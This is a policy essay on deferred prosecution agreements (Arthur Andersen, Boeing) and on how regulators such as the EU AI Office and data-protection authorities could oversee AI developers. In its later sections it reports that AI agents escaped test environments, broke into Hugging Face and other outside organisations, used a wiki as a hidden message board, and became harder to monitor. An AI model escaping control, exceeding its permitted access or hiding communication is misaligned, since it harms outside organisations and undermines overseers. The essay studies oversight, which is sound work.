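Prosecutors justify these agreements mainly by the harm a conviction could do to people who committed no crime. The standard example is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which prosecutors charged in 2002 with obstructing the investigation of its client Enron. Clients left, a jury convicted the firm, and 28,000 people lost their jobs when it collapsed. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. In 2003 the Justice Department revised its guidance to name deferred prosecution as an option,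 and the number of agreements rose sharply afterwards.

Andersen was unusual because its business depended on its reputation for honesty and a convicted accountant could not audit public companies. Shirley recounts that Gabriel Markoff, a legal scholar, studied public companies convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that had gone out of business because of the conviction. This finding weakens the argument for leniency but doesn't refute it. Prosecutors had the Andersen case in mind throughout those years and presumably spared the companies they thought most likely to collapse, so the convicted ones may have survived because they were stronger to begin with.

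Critics of DPAs also assume that a conviction deters better because it does more damage to a company's reputation. Alexander and Arlen argue that a conviction should do no more reputational damage than a DPA when everything else about the case is the same. Customers and lenders care whether the company is likely to cheat them in future. They judge this from the facts of the crime and the reforms that followed, and prosecutors can publish the same facts and demand the same reforms with either a DPA or a conviction. Prosecutors choose between the two for reasons that reveal little about future risk, so outsiders should infer little from the choice. A conviction also doesn't always shut a company out of government contracts, since agencies can often waive the exclusion, or impose one without a conviction.

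Their argument is theoretical, but it fits the British share-price data, in which the reputational loss depended on who the victims were. It is weaker for companies that depend on a licence, because a conviction can have automatic effects.

De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), in *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, tested whether DPAs protect the innocent. They compared 109 companies that had signed DPAs or non-prosecution agreements with 496 that the government had prosecuted. The shares of the companies with agreements underperformed those of the prosecuted companies by 15.5 percentage points after one year and 21.4 points after three. These figures are adjusted for expected returns. Changes in sales and staff numbers were also about 11 points worse at the companies with agreements, so the employees whom the agreements were meant to protect seem to have done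 worse.

The draft is marked preliminary, and the result has other possible explanations. Prosecutors are supposed to consider collateral damage when deciding whether to offer a DPA, so the companies that get one may already have been more fragile. Prosecuted companies may also have suffered most of their losses before their cases ended, which would make their later performance look better. The draft does show that a company can still fare badly after a DPA.

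### What companies do afterwards

Critics often point to companies that settle repeatedly. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes such deals, counted 38 repeat offenders in a 2019 report. In 2021 Lisa Monaco, then the deputy attorney general, said that 10 to 20 percent of the Justice Department's significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with it before. Shirley found 22 companies with more than one settlement between 2001 and 2018, including JPMorgan with four.

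These counts do not show that leniency causes reoffending. Companies that sign DPAs tend to be very large, so they have more employees who might commit a crime and more regulators who might notice. Measuring the effect of leniency would require estimating what the same companies would have done after a guilty plea.

Shirley made the most direct attempt to answer this question. The sample contained the 127 DPAs and NPAs, treated as one group, and 85 guilty pleas by US public companies. The analysis covered 2003 to 2018. It compared each company's record before and after its first settlement, then compared the change in the DPA and NPA group with the change among companies that pleaded guilty.

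After a DPA, a company's chance of committing a crime in a given year that the Justice Department later prosecuted fell by about 14 percentage points. It did not detectably change after a guilty plea, and the difference between the groups was unlikely to be due to chance. The pattern was similar for accounting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, with a fall of 8 points after DPAs and none after pleas. For these cases, the difference between the groups was clear only among companies that had committed financial crimes.

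By contrast, the chance that a company would violate a federal, state or local regulation in a given year rose by about 7 percentage points after a DPA and stayed level after a plea. Shirley's abstract presents this as a difference between the two kinds of settlement, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Among companies that had committed financial crimes, violations rose after both kinds of settlement, and the estimated rise was larger after pleas. The study provides fair evidence that DPAs do not stop regulatory violations, but little evidence that guilty pleas do better.

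The fall in crime is also hard to interpret because every company in the sample had committed a crime before it settled, so on average its record was bound to look better afterwards. The improvement would look larger after a crime that had lasted for years, as bribery schemes often do, than after a single spill. Prosecutors used DPAs in 38 of the 43 foreign bribery cases and guilty pleas in 30 of the 34 environmental cases, so the kind of crime may explain some of the advantage of DPAs. Among financial crimes alone, the estimated fall was no larger after DPAs than after pleas, though only 18 of those cases ended in pleas.

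The two groups differ in other ways. DPA companies had average assets of about $75 billion, against $28 billion for those that pleaded guilty. Banks and other financial firms signed 29 DPAs and entered four pleas. A regulator was pursuing the company at the same time in 64 percent of DPA cases and in none of the plea cases. A company with a second agency watching it has more reason to behave well, whatever prosecutors do. Shirley describes the results as associations because prosecutors also do not publish why they chose a DPA or a plea.

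Shirley also found no clear advantage in any particular term, including a monitor, a compliance officer or a new compliance programme. Research by Lindsey Gallo, Kendall Lynch and Rimmy Tomy, which Shirley summarises, suggests that monitors help for a while. Companies with a monitor committed fewer regulatory violations during the term and more after the monitor left. This would be expected if the companies, like plants on Harrington's watch list, were responding to being watched and had not changed their habits.

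Coffee (2022) argues in *Crime and the Corporation* that corporate criminal liability could deter crime but largely fails to, because prosecutors combine DPAs and NPAs with very generous credit for compliance programmes that did not work. This view is harsher than the evidence above requires. Byars has also pointed out that earlier DPAs do not count towards a company's criminal record under the sentencing guidelines, though they do for individuals (Corporate Crime Reporter, *Kaleb Byars on the Double Standard in the Sentencing Guidelines*). A company that has signed one can therefore be sentenced for its next crime as a first offender.

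### Boeing

In the Boeing case, prosecutors declared that a major company had broken its deferred prosecution agreement. Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The pilots were unfamiliar with changes Boeing had made to MCAS, an automatic flight-control system. The victims' families knew little about the criminal investigation of Boeing. According to the history in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the Justice Department told a representative of the families in February 2020 that it was not conducting one. It later apologised and blamed a communication failure among its own staff.

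In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the federal government and filed a three-year DPA the same day. Boeing admitted that two employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, about MCAS. The agreement required a compliance and ethics programme but no independent monitor. In 2022 a jury acquitted the only employee charged, a former chief technical pilot. In 2023 a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, found that the department had violated the families' right to be consulted, but that he had no power to change the agreement.

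Two days before the agreement's term ended in January 2024, a panel blew off a 737 Max in flight. In May the department told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce the compliance programme it had promised. The timeline in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* shows that Boeing agreed in July to plead guilty and that O'Connor rejected the plea in December. He objected to the terms for choosing a monitor, which included a diversity requirement and gave the court little say.

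The case was heading for trial in June 2025. That May, under a new administration, the department offered Boeing an NPA worth $1.1 billion, with a compliance consultant in place of a monitor, and asked Judge O'Connor to dismiss the charge. He did so in November. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that O'Connor found the families' arguments compelling but believed case law did not let him block the dismissal just because he disagreed about the public interest. The families' lawyer noted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that O'Connor had found the deal inconsistent with the public interest.

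The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, ruled against the families on 31 March 2026. It held that Boeing's breach had released the department from the 2021 agreement, so there was nothing left in that agreement to challenge. The court also found that the department had properly consulted the families about the 2025 deal, and that the law on victims' rights gave the court no power to review whether the dismissal was right. It did not decide whether a court can ever set such an agreement aside. In May it refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

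Boeing had admitted the facts and, in the government's view, broken its promises, yet it ended up without a conviction, under a milder kind of agreement than the one it had broken. The department did secure more money and avoid the risk of an acquittal, which the pilot's trial had shown to be real. But other companies with DPAs can see how the government treated a breach in one of its best-known cases, and they may lower their estimate of *e*, the chance of escalation. Timing also mattered, because prosecutors found the breach after the term was over, and Boeing had no monitor who could have told them sooner.

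### What judges can do in the United States and Britain

American courts have almost no power over the terms of these deals. In 2015 a federal judge rejected a DPA with Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company, because he thought it too lenient, and an appeals court overruled him the next year. Courts leave the choice of whom to prosecute to the government, which is also why O'Connor thought he had no power to intervene.

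A judge may never see an NPA, so prosecutors are not required to publish it. The Justice Department publishes many agreements but withholds others. Jon Ashley, a law librarian who helped build the registry that Shirley and Byars used, had to sue for unreleased agreements under freedom-of-information law. The best-known secret agreement protected an individual, the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Federal prosecutors in Florida signed it in 2007 without telling his victims, and its text became public only after litigation, in 2009.

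Britain gave judges much more say when it introduced DPAs in 2014. Only organisations can have one. Once talks have begun, the prosecutor must ask a judge in a private hearing whether a deal is likely to be in the interests of justice and whether its proposed terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. When the two sides have settled the agreement, the judge applies the same tests and, if the judge approves it, must give reasons in open court. The prosecutor then publishes the agreement, the statement of facts and the judge's reasons, unless publication would prejudice a trial.

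A judge's published reasons let outsiders see what the judge weighed and dispute the result. When Rolls-Royce settled a bribery case for £497 million in 2017, Sir Brian Leveson wrote that his first reaction had been to wonder when any company would face prosecution if this one did not. He then explained why he approved the deal anyway, relying heavily on the company's cooperation and its change of leadership. No American DPA comes with comparable reasons. Judicial approval may still be a weak check on the terms, because the judge hears only from two parties who both want the deal. In the UK scheme's first ten years no judge publicly refused one, though a refusal at the private hearing might never become known.

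The British cases also show that a judge's approval does not make the admitted facts true. Tesco's supermarket business paid a £129 million penalty in 2017 over false accounting. Courts later acquitted all three former executives charged, two of them after the judge ruled that they had no case to answer. Courts also acquitted former managers of Sarclad, a maker of steel industry equipment, and of Serco, an outsourcing company, after their employers had signed DPAs. The Serco prosecution collapsed because the Serious Fraud Office, which handles most British DPAs, failed to disclose evidence to the defence.

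An individual's acquittal does not mean that the company committed no crime, since prosecutors must prove more against each person. But the company has strong reasons to accept the prosecutor's version of events, and the employees it implicates take no part in the negotiations. They may face an untested accusation for years. The acquittals also weaken Alexander and Arlen's best argument for DPAs, which depends on the company's cooperation leading to convictions of individuals.

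### The current American policy

On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice adopted a single policy for all corporate crime except antitrust, which has its own leniency scheme. Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes the policy's three levels. A company avoids prosecution if it promptly reports misconduct the department did not know about, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, unless aggravating circumstances apply. A company that narrowly misses those conditions gets a non-prosecution agreement of less than three years, no monitor, and a fine 50 to 75 percent below the bottom of the guideline range. In all other cases prosecutors decide the form of the settlement and can cut the fine by at most half.

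The policy is stricter than its predecessor on repeat offenders. Any criminal settlement in the past five years now counts as an aggravating circumstance, as does an older one for similar misconduct. The policy is more lenient about imposing monitors, continuing a move away from them that Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) describes. If monitors improve conduct only while they are present, the department is giving up a modest benefit, but it is also losing its best source of information about whether companies keep their promises.

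Prosecutors will publish their decision when they decline a case under the policy, according to the law firm McCarter & English. In the earlier example, where the sanction was €20 million, a company whose report would be published came forward only if it thought the chance of discovery was above 80 percent. If a conviction would cost €200 million instead, reporting still costs €40 million, but the expected cost of staying silent is €230 million multiplied by the chance of discovery, so the company reports once it thinks that chance is above 17 percent. A large enough sanction can therefore get companies to report even when their reports will be published, provided they believe the government will impose it, which the Boeing case gives them some reason to doubt.

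### Equivalents for AI companies

Most rules written for AI carry no criminal liability, so breaking them gives prosecutors no charge to defer. The EU's AI Act provides for administrative fines, California's SB 53 provides for civil penalties, and state attorneys general have reached civil settlements with AI firms. Ordinary criminal law still applies to AI companies, however. The closest parallel to Boeing would be a developer whose staff lied to a government agency about a model's safety tests, or to investors about what the model could do. American prosecutors could offer that developer a DPA under existing law.

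Regulators without criminal powers could copy the structure by setting a fine and suspending it while the developer carries out agreed repairs. Unlike binding commitments under the AI Act, a suspended fine could rest on a published statement of what went wrong, which other developers could compare with their own practices. The British acquittals are a reason to let employees and affected outsiders comment on the statement before the regulator publishes it. The fines are probably large enough to work, since the AI Act's cap of 3 percent would be €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in yearly turnover.

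A monitor would be more useful in an AI company than in most others, because outsiders cannot measure what happens to unreleased models. The monitor would need access to internal test results and the technical skill to interpret them, and few people have that skill without ties to one of the developers. Monitors also leave after two or three years, by which time the developer will have replaced the models they examined. If conduct worsens after they leave, as Gallo and her colleagues found, it would affect models that no independent person has examined.

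The terms would have to be more precise than Boeing's. Prosecutors took more than three years to enforce the company's promise to maintain an effective compliance programme. After the hacking incidents of 2026, an agreement could instead require a developer to test agents only on networks cut off from the internet, keep logs, and report any escape within a day. The regulator, or a court, could then use the logs to verify a breach before the agreement expired.

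The threat of sanctions works differently for AI developers. Fear of prison gives employees a strong reason to avoid a crime or cooperate with an investigation, and administrative fines on their company do not. The collateral damage that prosecutors feared after Arthur Andersen collapsed is also more plausible for an AI recall than for a conviction. A convicted manufacturer can usually keep its factories running, whereas withdrawing a model stops the products of every deployer that relies on it. To make a believable threat against a developer, an overseer will need a sanction that is stronger than a fine the developer can afford but less disruptive to customers than a recall, such as an order that bars new customers or new releases until the repairs are done.

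## Supervising AI developers: the bank model and the EU AI Office

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the AI policy research centre GovAI, Peter Wills argues that governments should supervise the developers of the most advanced models much as they supervise banks. The supervisors would know each company from the inside and could respond as they see fit. The power to hold back releases is central to his proposal. The EU's AI Office is the nearest working example, though it has weaker powers than he proposes.

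### Access in exchange for permission

Under Wills's scheme, a legislature would ban certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers above the threshold would send regular reports on their work, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could request more information, sit in on internal meetings and interview employees at every level.

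At first, supervisors would mostly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to the model or, in extreme cases, revoke the company's licence. A company that volunteered information could expect lighter treatment.

Wills thinks this suits AI because detailed rules would soon be out of date and many of the worst risks are still speculative. Officials could watch for those risks without restricting the technology in advance, and would also learn what developers do with unreleased models. That argument looks stronger after the summer of 2026, because the agents that hacked outside organisations were still being tested and a rule that applied only at release would not have covered them.

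The ban would also supply the leverage that bank supervisors get from charters and merger approvals. In the earlier example, a company that faced a secret €20 million sanction made a €10 million fix only if it put the chance of the sanction above 50 percent. Suppose a supervisor can instead hold back a release, without any publicity, until the company makes the fix, and the delay costs €90 million in lost sales. A company that refuses then risks €100 million, counting the fix it must still make, so it makes the fix at once if it puts the chance of a delay above 10 percent.

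### Objections to the bank model

Wills concedes that officials with this much discretion may act arbitrarily and leave companies unsure how to comply. They may defer too much to companies that could hire them at higher salaries, or be so zealous that they block useful products. Their remit may grow until they neglect the most serious risks. Their files will also attract hackers. He thinks good design and careful hiring can limit these problems.

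His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that governments should use supervision only where no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. He believes that frontier AI meets all three conditions.

The claim that nothing else would work is the hardest to defend. The bank studies compare stricter supervision with weaker supervision, but not with strict liability for accidents or with fixed tests that a model must pass before release. Governments have barely tried those alternatives on AI developers, so nobody can yet rule them out.

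Supervision might also fail. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had access and discretion, and banking has standard measures of liquidity, but they still hesitated. An AI supervisor would have to stop a release worth many millions based on test results that experts dispute. Officials who doubted their evidence would probably hesitate too, and a court would have no agreed standard for judging those who acted.

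The power to delay would make baseless demands as hard to refuse as justified ones, because the developer probably could not wait for a court to rule. Wills's proposal needs a quick way to appeal a supervisor's decision, but he does not describe one. He also does not discuss what supervisors should publish, although US bank regulators acted more often and sooner once they had to publish their orders.

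Close supervision takes a lot of people. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, or at least 120 in all. The AI Office had 140 staff in 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The office has fewer frontier developers to supervise, which helps. But a threshold based on computing power will have to fall as developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power, and a lower threshold would cover more companies than a small staff could know well.

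### What the AI Office can do

Under the AI Act, a developer does not need a licence from the Commission to train or release a model, but it must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold for "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* puts that threshold at 10^25 computing operations in training. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

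The Office's first power is to request information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company beforehand. Lawyers can write the reply, but the company remains responsible for it.

If the answers are not enough, or if the Act's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do it. It can demand access through a programming interface and ask for source code, according to Lawfare.

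The Commission can then request measures. It can tell a developer to meet its obligations, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A restriction could keep a particular version or function off the European market, which is the closest the Act comes to Wills's power of delay. But the Office would have to build a case for it, perhaps after the model was already on sale.

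The Commission can also impose fines, and the 3 percent cap would come to more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101, which governs these fines, sets the same cap for developers that ignore an information request or refuse access to a model, although Lawfare gives a cap of 1 percent for those failures. A company that thinks its documents prove a serious breach therefore cannot be sure that hiding them would reduce its fine.

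The European Commission must protect the information it collects, and in its guidelines for model developers it promised to keep intellectual property, trade secrets and other confidential business information private (European Commission, 2025). This duty is narrower than the secrecy around US bank examinations. It does not stop the Commission from naming a company or announcing a case. The guidelines also do not stop developers from discussing the questions they receive, whereas a US bank generally needs permission to reveal an examiner's findings.

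Since August 2026 the Office has had other ways to find out about problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three confidential channels, which are a complaint form, a channel for companies that build on someone else's model, and a secure tool for whistleblowers. These could matter as much as the fines, because a developer that expects an employee to report a fault is more likely to report it first.

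### Milder treatment for signatories

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns the Act's general duties for model developers into specific commitments on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed, while Meta was the most prominent developer to refuse.

In its guidelines, the Commission promises signatories "increased trust". The Office will focus on whether they follow the Code, and the Commission may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A developer that does not sign must show in another way that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models. A signatory that opts out of a chapter loses these benefits for the duties in that chapter.

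The Commission also promised that for the first year, which ended on 2 August 2026, it would not treat signatories as having broken the Code if they had not yet carried out every commitment. It would assume good faith and help them comply.

This saves effort if the companies that sign also behave well. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, and agents from both companies hacked outsiders. In the American research on self-policing, plants kept their promises more often when regulators watched them closely, so the Office could weaken the Code by asking its signatories fewer questions. It would do better to reduce signatories' paperwork while checking their most important claims as thoroughly as everyone else's.

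### Who told whom about Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic said that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests that should have kept them away from real systems. The Commission could not yet fine either company, but the duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" had applied since August 2025.

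Critics complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post. The Commission has not published a timeline that would confirm or refute this. When reporters asked about the incidents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission took them very seriously and was in close contact with the companies, but he gave no details of the discussions, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

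OpenAI could have argued that it had nothing to report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers events such as deaths, serious harm to property and the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at a software platform does not obviously fit. However, under the Commission's guidelines, the reporting duty also covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including cyberattacks. The guidelines are not legally binding, and they do not specify whether this means attacks on the model, attacks by it, or both.

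Later cases raised the same question about timing. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report. Cornelißen notes that Regnier would not say when the report arrived, although OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known of the episode for weeks. On 11 September outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of software packages, in May. Australia had a similar grievance over an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal.

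### The first requests for information

Reports of the first requests give different dates and numbers, mainly because they describe different moments and different groups of recipients. Mätzler dates the letters to 24 August. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some press reports give the date as 1 September, when the Commission discussed the requests with reporters again.

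Only some of the 30 companies had to answer detailed questions about dangerous models. Regnier described two sets of questions, one on safety and security and the other on copyright and transparency. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), relaying an interview with the commissioner Henna Virkkunen, reports that the safety questions went to selected developers and the copyright questions to more than 30 companies. Mätzler likewise reports that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Commission has not said how many developers received them.

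The safety questions covered protection against theft of a model by people or other AI systems. They also covered how much access outside evaluators get, what a developer does with their recommendations, and how it monitors a model after release.

Virkkunen said that some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients, but it confirmed that it was talking to both. The two companies with the best-known incidents may have avoided the first formal requests because they already had a private channel to the Office. The Office later judged the documents the two companies had volunteered to be insufficient, so the private channel may not have been an efficient alternative to formal requests.

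Virkkunen named both companies in October. By late November the Commission had asked them for further details, according to Uuk's summary of a report in Rapporteur. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

| 2026 | What the public learned | What stayed private |
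|---|---|---|
| July | The companies' own accounts of the breaches | When and how the companies told the Commission |
| Late August | More than 30 companies had received requests, and the topics | The recipients' names and their answers |
| September | OpenAI had filed a report on the Graz wiki | The report and its date of arrival |
| October and November | OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests, and the topics | Their answers |
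| Early December | The Commission was assessing the answers | Its assessment so far, and any decision to open a case |

Some of this secrecy protects trade secrets and weaknesses that have not been fixed. Publishing the dates on which incident reports arrived would reveal neither, and it would show whether companies report promptly. The companies were no more open than the Commission. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received the August requests, and none had responded by the time it published.

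### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

In December the Commission was reportedly preparing formal investigations, but their legal basis would be uncertain. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers had questioned in October whether it covers these incidents. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

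The Commission has some arguments for that view. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although the drafters probably had planned trials in mind rather than escapes. In its FAQ, the Commission also treats a model as on the market if the developer uses it internally for a process essential to a service it sells. The developers can reply that a security test is exactly what the exemption protects. If the developers win, the Office will have little authority over models that have been built but not released, the ones that most concern Wills.

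### What each approach would have produced

If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face and the AI Office, the Office could have asked at once for test networks with no route to the internet, and OpenAI's engineers could have explained the failure without lawyers editing every sentence. Nobody would have needed to decide whether the Act applied, because a company can agree to a change the law does not require. But Hugging Face's users might have heard nothing. Other developers would also have had less reason to examine their own tests, and Anthropic's disclosure in the same month shows that OpenAI was not the only company with the problem.

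If the Commission had instead opened a public case as soon as its powers began on 2 August, other developers would have learned that it thought the Act covered internal tests, and the public would have known who was investigating and why. But the companies would have had good reason to say as little as possible and to contest the exemption first. Naming them would have added little to the threat of a fine, since they had already announced the breaches themselves and had harmed outsiders, not their own customers.

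In practice, the companies published their own accounts and the Commission asked its questions in private. For months, outsiders had no official description of what had failed. The Office could have published a short notice describing the fault, the safeguards that would have prevented it, and the checks other developers should make. It could have kept the technical logs confidential and waited for the evidence before deciding who was to blame.

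### The draft rules of procedure

How much the public learns from a formal case will depend partly on the Commission's procedural rules. The AI Act leaves much of the procedure to later legislation, and draft rules from autumn 2026 cover access to the file, limitation periods and publication. EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, already have rules on all three, so they are the natural comparison.

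Access to the file lets an accused company read the Commission's evidence before it answers the charges. In competition cases, the company can see most of the file but not other companies' business secrets or the Commission's internal papers. The file in an AI case might also contain logs from a hacked company and messages from a whistleblower. If the rules let a developer work out who had reported it, fewer employees would come forward. But if the rules hide too much, the developer cannot defend itself, and a court may annul the fine. Outsiders normally have no right to see the file.

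A limitation period sets how long the Commission has to impose a fine. Competition law allows five years for most breaches and three for failures such as misleading answers to an information request. An investigative step by the Commission restarts the period, up to a total of twice its length. A long period lets the Office try private dialogue first without losing its chance to impose a fine. If the period is short, developers could gain by dragging out the talks. But with a long period, a developer may have replaced the model several times before the Commission reaches a decision.

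The AI Act requires less publication of enforcement decisions than US banking law does. Under its article on fines for model developers, the Commission must inform the AI Board, a body of national representatives, as appropriate, but the article does not itself require the Commission to publish its decisions. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission must publish its main decisions, including the company's name and any penalty, while protecting confidential information. The same rule for AI would let other developers learn what conduct led to a fine. It would not reveal cases that the Office settled through dialogue or dropped, so the Office should also publish how many of those there are and what they concerned.

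### Enforcement now or cooperation first

The open letter of November 2026 came from three organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They urge the Commission to use all its powers and want the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored in evaluations. They argue that full enforcement would also benefit European companies. Uuk's newsletter, which summarised the letter, belongs to the Future of Life Institute, which itself campaigns for AI safety.

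The Commission argues that dialogue lets it clear up questions and improve a developer's practices without the delay of a formal procedure. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice". The Office planned to continue them after August and, if anything, intensify them, keeping its formal powers for cases where dialogue was not enough. The Commission's guidelines also encourage developers to talk to the Office while a model is still in training, when changes are cheaper than after release. The Office has few staff, and a series of disputed fines could occupy most of them.

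The first year's evidence for this approach is mixed. Anthropic offered its Mythos model to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, before the Commission could demand access, and by 10 September the agency was testing the newer Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But in March an AI Office official said that the larger developers had been hesitant to share information, even the training data summary the Act requires, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*). The Office could not yet fine anyone then, so this is better evidence of what dialogue achieved without the threat of a penalty than of what it can achieve now.

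The Commission's record with online platforms suggests how it might proceed. It opened a formal case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the Digital Services Act's main duties taking effect in 2023, but did not fine the company until December 2025. Lawfare argues that platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission opened cases and published preliminary findings, though it offers no measurements.

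The signatories of the letter and the Commission both expect the Office to talk to developers, but they disagree about how long it should do so before using its other powers. The Office could narrow that disagreement by setting a deadline for each dialogue and announcing at the deadline whether the developer has done what the Office asked.

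## Data protection authorities, attorneys general and AI safety institutes

As of early December 2026, the AI Office had not yet opened a formal case, but privacy regulators had been dealing with AI companies for more than three years. They act under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, or the version Britain kept after leaving the EU. American state attorneys general have used consumer and charity law. Some of these cases took place almost entirely in public and others in private, and the outcomes of several are known.

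### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the president of the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, used an emergency power to act before the full board met and ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) repeats his reasons, which included false information in ChatGPT's answers and the lack of any age check, although OpenAI intended the service for people over 13.

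The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. According to IRIS Merlin, a European newsletter on media law, OpenAI blocked Italian users and told the authority it wanted to find a shared solution. According to Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), the authority offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of demands by 30 April. ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published an explanation of how it used personal data for training, given Europeans a form to object to that use, and begun asking users to confirm their age. It had not yet introduced the proper age-verification system the authority required.

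The Garante and OpenAI negotiated, but the Garante published both of its orders and at least six statements in those four weeks, so people in Italy knew why ChatGPT had disappeared and what would bring it back. Other European authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT that April, which gave OpenAI reason to expect similar orders elsewhere if it resisted.

In December 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and not being open about it, as ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported. The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025, and the Garante removed it from its website. The court annulled it on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The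 ruling also cancelled an order for OpenAI to run a media campaign about AI training, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) by Wilson Sonsini, which represented OpenAI.

PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court found Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, without finding the company innocent. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment normally leads cross-border cases against it. OpenAI had no EU establishment when Italy began its case, so any national authority could act, but it had set one up in Dublin before Italy finished. A company under investigation may therefore gain by opening an office where it expects a more lenient regulator, although Dublin was an obvious choice for OpenAI because many of its American rivals have their European headquarters there.

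The ban led to changes in ChatGPT within a month, while the fine took 19 months to impose and was overturned 16 months later. According to PPC Land, it was the only GDPR fine any authority had imposed over the launch of a generative AI product. Other developers that looked to the case for guidance on training data have only the overturned decision, because the judgment does not address the question.

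### Meta's pause

Many large American technology companies answer mainly to Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) because their European headquarters are in Dublin. In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it planned to train its AI model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. The two sides talked privately for about three months, and in June Meta paused the plan.

The public learned very little at the time. The Data Protection Commission's statement, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024), is a single paragraph that welcomes the pause, credits "intensive engagement" for it and does not mention what had worried the regulator. The same day, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) disclosed in its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024) that it too had asked Meta to pause.

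It is hard to tell how much of this the private talks achieved. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, had filed complaints in 11 countries before the pause, asking the authorities to stop the plan before it took effect on 26 June, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being* reports that the DPC had at first intended to approve the plan and reconsidered after protests. The DPC later said that it had identified the problems itself from Meta's documents. Both accounts may be right, since officials can have doubts about a plan and still let it through if nobody else objects.

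In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, for an opinion on when AI training complies with the GDPR. The Board published it that December. Meta revised its plan and announced that it would start training on 27 May 2025, almost a year after the pause. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the changes. Users got more notice, a simpler objection form available in the app, and a way to make all their old posts private. Meta also filtered the training data and removed some identifying details. It had to send the DPC a report on how well the safeguards worked. The DPC expected the report in October 2025 but did not promise to publish it.

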